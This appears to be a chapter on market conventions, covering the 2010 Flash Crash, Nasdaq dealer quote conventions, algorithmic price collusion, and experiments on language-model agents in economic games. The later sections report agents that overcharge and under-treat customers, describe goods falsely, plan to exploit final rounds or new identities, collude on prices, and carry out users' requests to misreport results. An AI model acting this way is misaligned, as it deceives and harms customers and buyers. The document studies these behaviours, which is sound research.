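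A firm could test whether its program places large orders to influence other traders by running it in a simulated market where those traders can't see the orders. Someone who wants to sell would still have reason to place them, so if the program stops, their purpose was probably to influence others. The test needs simulated traders who respond realistically, and it could wrongly clear a program that places large orders both to trade and to influence others.

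### May 6, 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, an electronic-only futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. CFTC and SEC staff published an official reconstruction that autumn. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every account's trades in the contract. All times are New York time.

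1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect its shares against further losses. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Fast traders and market makers bought some of the contracts but soon reached the limits of what they would hold. The 16 fastest accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other market makers never more than 1,500.
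3. The fast traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to the official report, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.
5. An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

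Step 3 mattered because the program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by reselling the same contracts to each other, it sells 5,400, even though no new investors are buying.

The fall then spread to individual shares. Traders who had bought cheap futures sold shares to balance their positions, and many market makers in shares also withdrew. Nasdaq and other exchanges required registered market makers to post prices, but those who didn't want to trade could comply with a stub quote, a token offer to buy at a cent or sell at an extremely high price. Once the real offers had gone, orders to trade at any price were filled at the stub prices. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and was back at $39.51 within minutes. Somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.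 More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

It isn't clear that the market makers had broken a convention. Nobody had a duty to quote in the E-mini, whereas some market makers on the old trading floors had formal obligations to keep trading orderly. Staying in the market would also have been risky. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. A 5% fall in price cost about $2,700 per contract, so the fast traders could have lost up to $11 million on 4,000 contracts and over $90 million on the whole imbalance. Anyone who bought during the fall and held on would have recovered their losses within the hour, but nobody could know that at 2:45. Each firm had a good reason to stop buying, and prices collapsed because so many stopped at once.

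### Who was to blame?

The official report emphasised the large sale. CME Group (2010) replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. But much of that volume came from traders who resold within seconds, so it is a poor measure of how many contracts anyone wanted to keep. A better objection is that the fund sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, as prices rose. The sale alone can't explain the crash, though it could have set one off in a market already short of buyers.

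Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' buying and selling followed prices during the fall in much the same way as on the previous three days, while the slower market makers changed their pattern. This is evidence against a sudden change in the fast traders' behaviour, but they may still have made the crash worse, because a habit that is harmless on a quiet day can do damage when prices are falling. Just before the pause, fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped sharply. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes, as traders who pick off stale quotes do.

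Five years later, the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had also contributed to the crash. His program layered sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them as the price moved. The CFTC (2015) alleged that the program had run for more than two hours before the crash, putting close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, there were more than twice as many sell orders as buy orders by early afternoon. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

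Sarao's guilt doesn't settle whether he helped cause the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed every change in the visible E-mini order book, to the millisecond. They confirmed the excess of sell orders far from the current price, but found that such imbalances had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and agreed with the official explanation. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that he did the same thing thousands of times without a crash. That argument is weaker, because spoofing could be harmless on most days but do damage when the market is unusually fragile. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an indirect effect, in which programs monitoring distant orders treated the excess as a warning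 and other investors left the market.

They also noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving late as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The late reports may have frightened traders away, or the rush of trading may have delayed the reports. On present evidence, the large sale in a nervous market is the best-supported trigger, and market makers caused much of the damage by withdrawing. Sarao probably played a small part.

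### Pauses, price bands and the end of token quotes

Later that May, exchanges proposed pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes, the SEC told Congress. The pause would give buyers time to return. The SEC also banned stub quotes, such as the one-cent bids that market makers could use to meet their duty to quote. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes*, from December 6, 2010, market makers had to quote within set percentages of the best price in the market. They could still comply by offering to trade very few shares.

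Price bands began to replace the single-share pauses in 2013. Exchanges now reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is usually 5% for large companies, so under these bands Accenture, at about $40, could not have traded below roughly $38 without a pause first. The bands prevent trades at absurd prices while buyers are missing, but they don't require anyone to buy.

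A fixed safeguard can itself give market makers a reason to withdraw. On August 24, 2015, after share prices fell sharply around the world, the bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses, most of them in exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they own. Market makers usually keep a fund's price in line with those shares by buying one and selling the other. When trading in the fund or some of its shares was paused, they couldn't do this safely, so many quoted worse prices or stopped quoting.

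## Conventions worth losing, and price coordination learned by software

Market makers help investors by continuing to quote while prices fall, but Nasdaq dealers in the early 1990s had a convention that hurt investors. They avoided offering better prices. No rule required this, but a dealer who broke the convention could expect an angry phone call.

### The missing eighths

American share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Many dealers competed in each popular share, so their quotes should have fallen on all eight fractions. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20.125. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and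 sold them at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

Christie and Schultz had only the pattern in the quotes as evidence. The SEC later reviewed thousands of hours of taped phone calls and described the convention behind the pattern in its 1996 report. A dealer whose buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart changed them only in quarters of a dollar, while a dealer with a narrower spread could use eighths. Before May 1994, about 78% of American Nasdaq shares priced above $10 were quoted only in quarters. Senior traders taught new ones the practice as a professional ethic, and a New York trade association called breaking it "clearly UNETHICAL" in its newsletter.

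Dealers had a strong reason to police each other. A dealer usually filled a customer's order at the best price on the screen, even if a rival had posted that price, so one dealer's better quote reduced what all the others earned. Traders phoned dealers who posted better quotes to complain. A typical complaint, according to the Justice Department (1996), was "You're spoiling it for everybody." One trader told the SEC that as a junior he gave in to such calls because "I wanted to be accepted". Some traders also refused to trade with the dealers they complained about.

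The same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally on Instinet, a private trading system for professionals. Quotes there were anonymous, but the SEC thought it mattered more that they didn't change the public prices at which dealers filled customers' orders. Later evidence suggests that being recognised also helped keep Nasdaq's spreads wide, just as it helped keep diamond dealers honest. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found more odd fractions in anonymous Nasdaq quotes than in quotes that carried a dealer's name.

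### Publicity, prosecution and new rules

In late May 1994 the press reported Christie and Schultz's findings. Dealers and NASD officials met at Bear Stearns on May 24, and some dealers then narrowed their spreads in prominent shares. A companion study found that spreads fell suddenly and steeply in four of the five most heavily traded shares it examined (Benston, 2007, *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*).

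Elsewhere the change was slow. Dealers who started using odd eighths generally first narrowed their own spreads to less than 75 cents, so they were still following the convention. Dealer spreads this narrow were the norm in about 12% of shares priced above $10 before the publicity and 22% by July 1995.

Some economists dispute that this was collusion. Benston points out that the original study didn't look at spreads. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributes the avoidance to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer even when another dealer has a better quote. Dealers therefore win little business by improving their quotes. This may explain why few dealers wanted to break the convention, but it doesn't explain why other dealers needed to phone the ones who did.

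The Justice Department sued 24 firms in July 1996 and settled with them the same day. Its investigators had found no evidence that the dealers ever met to agree on the convention. The firms promised to stop following it, to record a sample of their traders' calls and to let officials listen in unannounced. The SEC censured the NASD, which committed $100 million over five years to better policing. Investors later settled a class action for $1.03 billion.

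In January 1997, Nasdaq adopted new order-handling rules approved by the SEC (1997). Dealers now had to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes, and an investor who wanted to bid an odd eighth had no reason to fear a dealer's phone call. The public could also see better prices that dealers had posted on private systems. Michael Barclay and colleagues (1999) found that spreads fell by about 30%, with no harm to the market.

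### Who gained from automated trading

Spreads kept narrowing as trading became automated, but other things also changed, including a switch from fractions to cents in 2001. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found a way to isolate the effect of automation. Until 2003, a specialist, the New York Stock Exchange's designated market maker in a share, had to update the best public quote by hand. The exchange then introduced software that updated the quote whenever the order book changed, which gave trading programs faster information. It switched shares over at different times, so the researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't yet. They measured automated trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the value of shares traded.

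Automation narrowed spreads in large companies' shares. Market makers lost less to traders with newer information, probably because programs could watch the market and update stale quotes with little effort. The study found no significant effect for smaller companies, though the test was weaker there.

Investors shared the benefit with the firms supplying quotes, which earned more per trade. This surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected competition to reduce those earnings. They suggest that good programs took time and money to build, so the first firms to have them faced little competition. The data end in 2005, ten years before the stale-quote races in the London data, so they can't show whether later gains in speed also helped investors.

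### How programs learn to keep prices high

Software can also create conventions that hurt buyers. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors (2020) showed that simple programs can learn to do this. They let two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, these programs could respond to both sellers' last prices, so they could punish a rival.

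Each product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between, and their profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices in steps and were back near the old level after about five to seven rounds. The first program gained from its cut for one round, then lost more than it had gained. Nobody had programmed this punishment, but the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it. The 85% fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

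Speed makes such punishment more effective. Suppose that two petrol stations each earn €500 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns €800 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn €300 a day for three days before prices recover. The punishment costs the undercutter €600. If the rival takes three days to respond, undercutting first brings in an extra €900, which more than covers that loss. If the rival has a program that responds within an hour, undercutting brings in at most an extra €12.50 and is not worthwhile. Software weakened most of what kept people restrained in auctions and ticket sales, but here it strengthens retaliation.

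Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) looked for this effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often stations changed prices and how quickly they reacted to rivals. Margins rose at adopting stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted, by 28% in the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had switched. This fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other, though the researchers couldn't observe how the programs set prices.

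Cruder programs can raise prices too. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, describes the common retail programs that simply copy a competitor's price, perhaps with a small adjustment. In one famous case, a bookseller's program charged 0.9983 times a rival's price while the rival's charged 1.270589 times the first. Each round raised the price by about 27%, and a book about flies reached $24 million. (From $100, that takes about 52 rounds.)

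A seller can exploit such copying. The FTC alleges that Amazon used a program called Project Nessie to predict when other shops' software would follow a price increase, raised prices in those cases and kept them high if the others followed. The program allegedly brought Amazon over $1 billion in extra profit.

### Trading programs and language models

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simulated trading programs can collude in two ways. The programs had private information about a share's value and made more money in total if each traded cautiously, because heavy buying pushes up the price.

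When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price moved surprisingly far, which suggested that somebody had traded too aggressively, they traded aggressively themselves for a while. When random trading was heavy, they couldn't identify who had caused a price move, but they still came to trade cautiously because of a bias in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of that trade's value and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. It corrected estimates that were too high because it kept making those trades.

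The distinction matters for a regulator. Telling programs what other trades would have earned could correct the learning bias, much as similar information did for Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders. But if the programs are punishing each other, more information could make breaches easier to spot and help the collusion last.

Language models can reach similar results without being trained in a particular market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4, now an old model, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and sales and wrote plans for later rounds. The researchers told the copies to pursue long-run profit and never mentioned collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the researchers warned against undermining profitability than when they noted that a lower price usually sells more. In their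 plans, the copies often wrote about avoiding a price war. A shop owner could therefore set off tacit collusion with ordinary business instructions. In simulated vending businesses, language models have even formed cartels.

Platforms and sellers can also exploit buyers' agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping agent that favoured products at the top of a list, as real language models tend to. When the platform learned to sell the top places and the sellers learned to write descriptions that swayed the agent, buyers' gains fell by 37%. When only the sellers learned, buyers' gains rose by almost 10%, because better products still came first. The percentages are rough because the agent followed a formula fitted to earlier measurements.

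### Breaking the coordination

One person who sets prices by hand can disrupt coordination among programs. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves this in a model where N sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1 and the cheapest gets every sale. Programs can hold the price at 1 by threatening to cut their prices sharply and permanently if anyone undercuts them. The person ignores the threat and follows a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rivals.

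Threats keep sellers in line only if undercutting doesn't pay. With ten sellers sharing the profit, a typical one gets about a tenth, so the punishment must leave an undercutter with no more than that. But a no-regret seller captures a sizeable share of whatever profit is available, so the programs can hold it to a tenth only by keeping the price low. If the person replaces a program with no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most roughly

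(1 + ln N)/N

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. It therefore offers buyers little protection in small markets, where programs collude most easily. If M people set prices by hand, the limit is about M/e^(M − 1) no matter which sellers they are, or 0.41 for three people and 0.09 for five.

The exception is programs that detect which sellers have switched to a person and adjust their strategies in response, because these can keep the price high with any number of sellers. The result is a theorem about idealised sellers, but Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments consistent with it, where prices rose as pricing programs replaced more of the people.

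### The law in late 2026

The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. In the Nasdaq case, the government had traders' phone calls as evidence. Two programs that have learned to punish price cuts leave no such evidence, and Schwartz concludes that the act doesn't cover coordination without an agreement. The FTC therefore challenged Project Nessie under its separate power over unfair methods of competition, and in 2024 a judge let that claim proceed. Schwartz proposes that firms also have a duty to ensure their pricing programs aren't too easy to lead into high prices.

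Most cases involve rivals that use the same software. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas casino hotels that licensed pricing software from one company, Cendyn. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* explains that the complaint lacked facts suggesting the hotels had agreed with each other.

In July 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached the opposite result for Atlantic City hotels. Guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) alleged that the hotels gave Cendyn's software their current, private prices and occupancy, and charged its recommended rate 90% of the time. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first algorithmic price-fixing claim that a federal appeals court had let survive a motion to dismiss. The guests still have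 to prove their allegations.

The Justice Department has also been pursuing RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports a proposed settlement with another large landlord and a ruling that lets a group of states continue their own claims. In September, department official Daniel Glad advised companies to find out whether their pricing tools pool competitors' private information. He added that in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

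States have also passed laws, including California's on shared pricing algorithms, which took effect in January 2026. New York prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", but a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision on September 29. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she held that the recommendations are commercial speech and that the provision probably restricts them unlawfully, though she called it a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

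### Which conventions deserve protection?

The people who keep a convention are poor judges of its worth. Nasdaq traders sincerely thought it unprofessional to quote an odd eighth. More useful questions are who loses when people keep the convention, who loses when somebody breaks it, and whether outsiders who understood those losses would agree to the convention. Outsiders are people who depend on the market but had no part in making the convention, such as investors, fans and hotel guests.

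| Convention | Cost when kept | Cost when broken | Would outsiders agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fan takes one place in a ticket queue | Brokers, and fans who would pay to skip it | Fans further back | Probably |
| Traders place only orders they mean to honour | Spoofers | Everyone who relies on the order book | Yes |
| Dealers quote only in quarters | Investors | Other dealers | No |
| Pricing programs don't undercut each other | Buyers | Other sellers | No |
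| Fast traders leave stale quotes alone | Fast traders | Market makers, then investors through the spread | It depends on the spread |

Some answers depend on facts that a convention's defenders may have wrong. A Nasdaq dealer could have argued that wide spreads paid for his willingness to deal in thinly traded shares, and an investor who believed him might have accepted the spreads. The results of the 1997 reforms count against that argument. The evidence on stale quotes is less clear. The answer there depends on whether picking off slow dealers widens spreads on balance, the question the court raised in *Timpinaro*.

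## How much human restraint language models carry over

Bidding and pricing programs follow informal conventions only if a programmer writes them in. A large language model may learn some in training. Developers first train it to predict human writing, including complaints about queue-jumpers and advice on keeping customers, and then train it to be helpful and considerate. But they also train it to solve problems and finish tasks, and its user may tell it to make as much money as it can. A language-model agent might therefore show restraint that earlier software lacked, or it might work out faster than a person would that restraint is unprofitable.

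Experimental games help show which pull is stronger because the experimenter knows the exact payoff of each choice. They also remove most of what protects conventions in real markets. Cheating takes no more effort than cooperating, and nobody can retaliate in a game played only once. Any remaining restraint has to come from the model's training or instructions.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whatever each put in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a version with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A player who puts in c tokens ends up with

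20 − c + 1.6 × (total in the pot)/7

| | Other six put in 20 each | Other six put in nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player puts in 20 | 32.0 | 4.6 |
| Player puts in nothing | 47.4 | 20.0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Each player earns more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do, but everyone gets 32 if all contribute and only 20 if nobody does.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simpler version, played once, in which four players each contribute everything or nothing and the pot doubles. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away. The rate fell by about 60% when it first worked through five or six reasoning steps, and was 33% with 15 steps. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before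 answering.

| Contributions in 100 trials | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking) | 99 | 93 |

The result may partly reflect how the models understood their task. GPT-4o wrote its own reasoning steps, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". If a model treats the game as a problem with a correct answer, that answer is to contribute nothing, at least for a player who wants only points. Claude's drop was small, so reasoning doesn't have to lead a model to that answer.

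Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% at the start to below 50% by the end. A few players with less restraint can reduce cooperation among the rest, as in the threshold example with three programs.

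### When players can punish

Among people, punishment usually keeps contributions up. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models the option to punish. In each of 15 rounds, a player chose a group with or without sanctions. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 extra tokens, and could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. A free-rider among six contributors earns 47.4 tokens instead of 32, a gain of 15.4. If each of the six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, so even this small amount of punishment makes free-riding unprofitable.

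| | Average contribution | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (an earlier experiment) | 18.3 | not given | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The two o1 models, both reasoning models, often contributed little or nothing. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of another model, o3-mini, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, even though the share of free-riders also rose, from 7% to 30%.

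All the models, including the cooperative ones, punished less than people did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar gap. Adding a punishment stage raises people's final-round contributions by roughly twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered the model agents' contributions. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. Diamond dealers and cotton merchants kept their conventions partly because they would go to some trouble to punish offenders, and agents like these would not provide that support.

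### Newer models

More recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which were about cooperation. Most games ran for ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. This is probably because partners can retaliate in a repeated game, so careful reasoning also reveals selfish reasons to cooperate.

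The developer made a much larger difference. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. The rate for OpenAI's small models had been 50% two generations earlier, whereas the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. A firm that upgrades its agent may therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less often.

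These averages aren't strictly comparable. The larger models played only scripted opponents, and played each one once per game, while the smaller models also played each other. A model that faces more opponents that cheat will cooperate less. But the gap remains in a fairer comparison, limited to moves made just after a partner cooperated. On those moves, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

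Most of the restraint that language models show depends on how their partners behave. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. This resembles what Bicchieri calls a social norm, which people follow as long as enough others do.

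De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is always in the player's own interest. The three newer models cooperated every time, but three older ones, including GPT-4o, did so only about 60% of the time. The older models evidently misread the payoffs, so their choices in other games are a poor measure of goodwill.

The last round is the best test of whether a model cooperates without fear of retaliation. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always cheated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described the partner as cooperative. In Affonso's games, which didn't describe the partner that way, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 57%. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Some models therefore show more restraint than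 people when nothing enforces it, while others show none.

Models seem to show less restraint in single games between strangers. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently cheat in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when the partners kept changing, as they do in a large market. Binding contracts and neutral mediators increased it most.

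### Sellers who know more than buyers

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox often can't tell whether the old one needed replacing. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer whose problem is fixed gains 10, minus the price.

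Suppose a customer with a big problem agrees to pay 8 for the expensive treatment. If the seller is honest, each of them gains 2. But the rules of the basic game also allow the seller to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, in which case the seller makes 6 and the customer loses 8.

Erlei and Meub varied the one sentence in the sellers' instructions that stated the sellers' objective. The table shows the results over 16 rounds in which customers couldn't recognise sellers, alongside the results for people in an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

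| Sellers | Under-treated big problems | Overcharged | Profit per seller per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 2.36 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 62% | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff only | 100% | 99% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness only | 2% | 4% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff only | 6% | 7% | −0.82 |

People cheated often but not always, while GPT-5.1 cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the sentence that gave its objective. With no objective, it behaved much like a selfish seller. This condition wasn't quite neutral, though, because the instructions still told the model to stay in character and "find a strategy to play this game", which may have suggested playing for profit.

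The honest sellers made no money, mainly because they set their prices too low. A business owner is unlikely to keep an agent that makes no money, so the honesty in these two rows may not last in a real market unless someone finds an instruction that produces both honesty and sensible prices.

Letting customers recognise sellers reduced overcharging among people from 79% to 62%. Among GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective, it reduced under-treatment to 87% but raised overcharging to 100%. The GPT-5.1 customers looked mostly at prices and went back to cheap sellers that had cheated them, so being recognised gave sellers little reason to stop cheating.

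Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop called TruthMarketTwin, with GPT-4o as both buyer and seller. A seller makes $4 on an honestly described high-quality product, $1 on an honestly described low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality one described as high-quality. The deceived buyer loses $4. Buyers see a seller's past ratings but can't inspect the goods.

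With ratings alone, buyers received on average 46 falsely described products in 357 sales, or 13%. Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could win by showing that the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds a quarter. With deposits available, false descriptions fell to 14 in 462 sales, or 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more.

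Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked about their plans. Every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63% showed an intention to escape a bad record by re-entering the market under a new identity. Such questions can influence a model's answers, and the sellers behaved better than their stated plans would suggest. The amount of cheating also depended on the set-up. In other runs, sellers could exchange messages and the researchers added news of financial trouble, which they expected to encourage fraud, but false descriptions under ratings alone came to only 7 to 10. Because the study used one old model and five runs per condition, its evidence that deposits help is more convincing than any particular rate of lying.

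### What people ask an agent to do

An agent can also change how its principal behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting all sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

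| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number ("if 3, report 3") | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Writing "if 3, report 6" is an explicit instruction to lie, but turning a dial towards profit achieves the same thing without anyone having to state the lie. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have missed it six times in seven. However, the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls.

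In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the share was no higher when the agent was a model. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although they earned more by complying. In a second task, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, models complied about 60% of the time. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with about 25 to 40% of such requests.

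A general reminder about honesty did little to stop the three newer models from misreporting. An explicit ban on misreporting this task, added at the end of the user's message, worked best. All four models are now old, so the compliance rates may not describe current models. The results for the dial don't depend on any model, because the program behind it just adjusted the numbers.

### Disposition, objective and distance

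These experiments can separate three causes of an agent's misconduct. Affonso compared different models in the same game, which shows differences in disposition. Erlei and Meub gave the same model different objectives. In the dial experiment, a simple program with no dispositions did the cheating, so the fall in honesty must come from the moral distance between the person and the lie.

An agent's willingness to cheat and the user's distance from the cheating multiply each other's effects. If a quarter of users ask an agent to cheat and human agents carry out 40% of these requests, 10 jobs in 100 end in cheating. With models that carry out 95%, the number rises to about 24. If a vaguer way of giving instructions then leads half of users to ask, it rises to about 48. Training the models to be as reluctant as human agents would lower it to 20, still twice the original number because more users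 would be asking.

Telling an agent to maximise profit makes it cheat more, even if nobody asked it to cheat. A garage owner who gives this instruction may never have thought of under-treating customers, and may not find out that it happens. In the simulated repair market, agents under-treated customers even without the instruction.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more generously through agents in a game where a group can lose its money if its members contribute too little in total. Letting customers read an agent's objective may even give an honest seller an advantage. Erlei and Meub cite an experiment in which considerate human experts outcompeted selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model with a published objective.

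### From games to markets

People who cheat in the die-roll task are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport, so the task has some value in predicting human behavior elsewhere. None of the experiments on language models observed the same agent in both a game and a real market, and there are reasons to expect a weaker link between the two than in people.

Small changes in the set-up can change how much models cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models without explicit reasoning. In one dilemma, a version of Llama 4 went from 100% cooperation to 0.2%, back to 99% and down to zero as the researchers varied how many past rounds it could see. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), OpenAI models that had never cooperated in a public goods game coordinated perfectly once they could exchange messages. Real agents can often talk to each other, so games without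 messages may understate how well they would cooperate.

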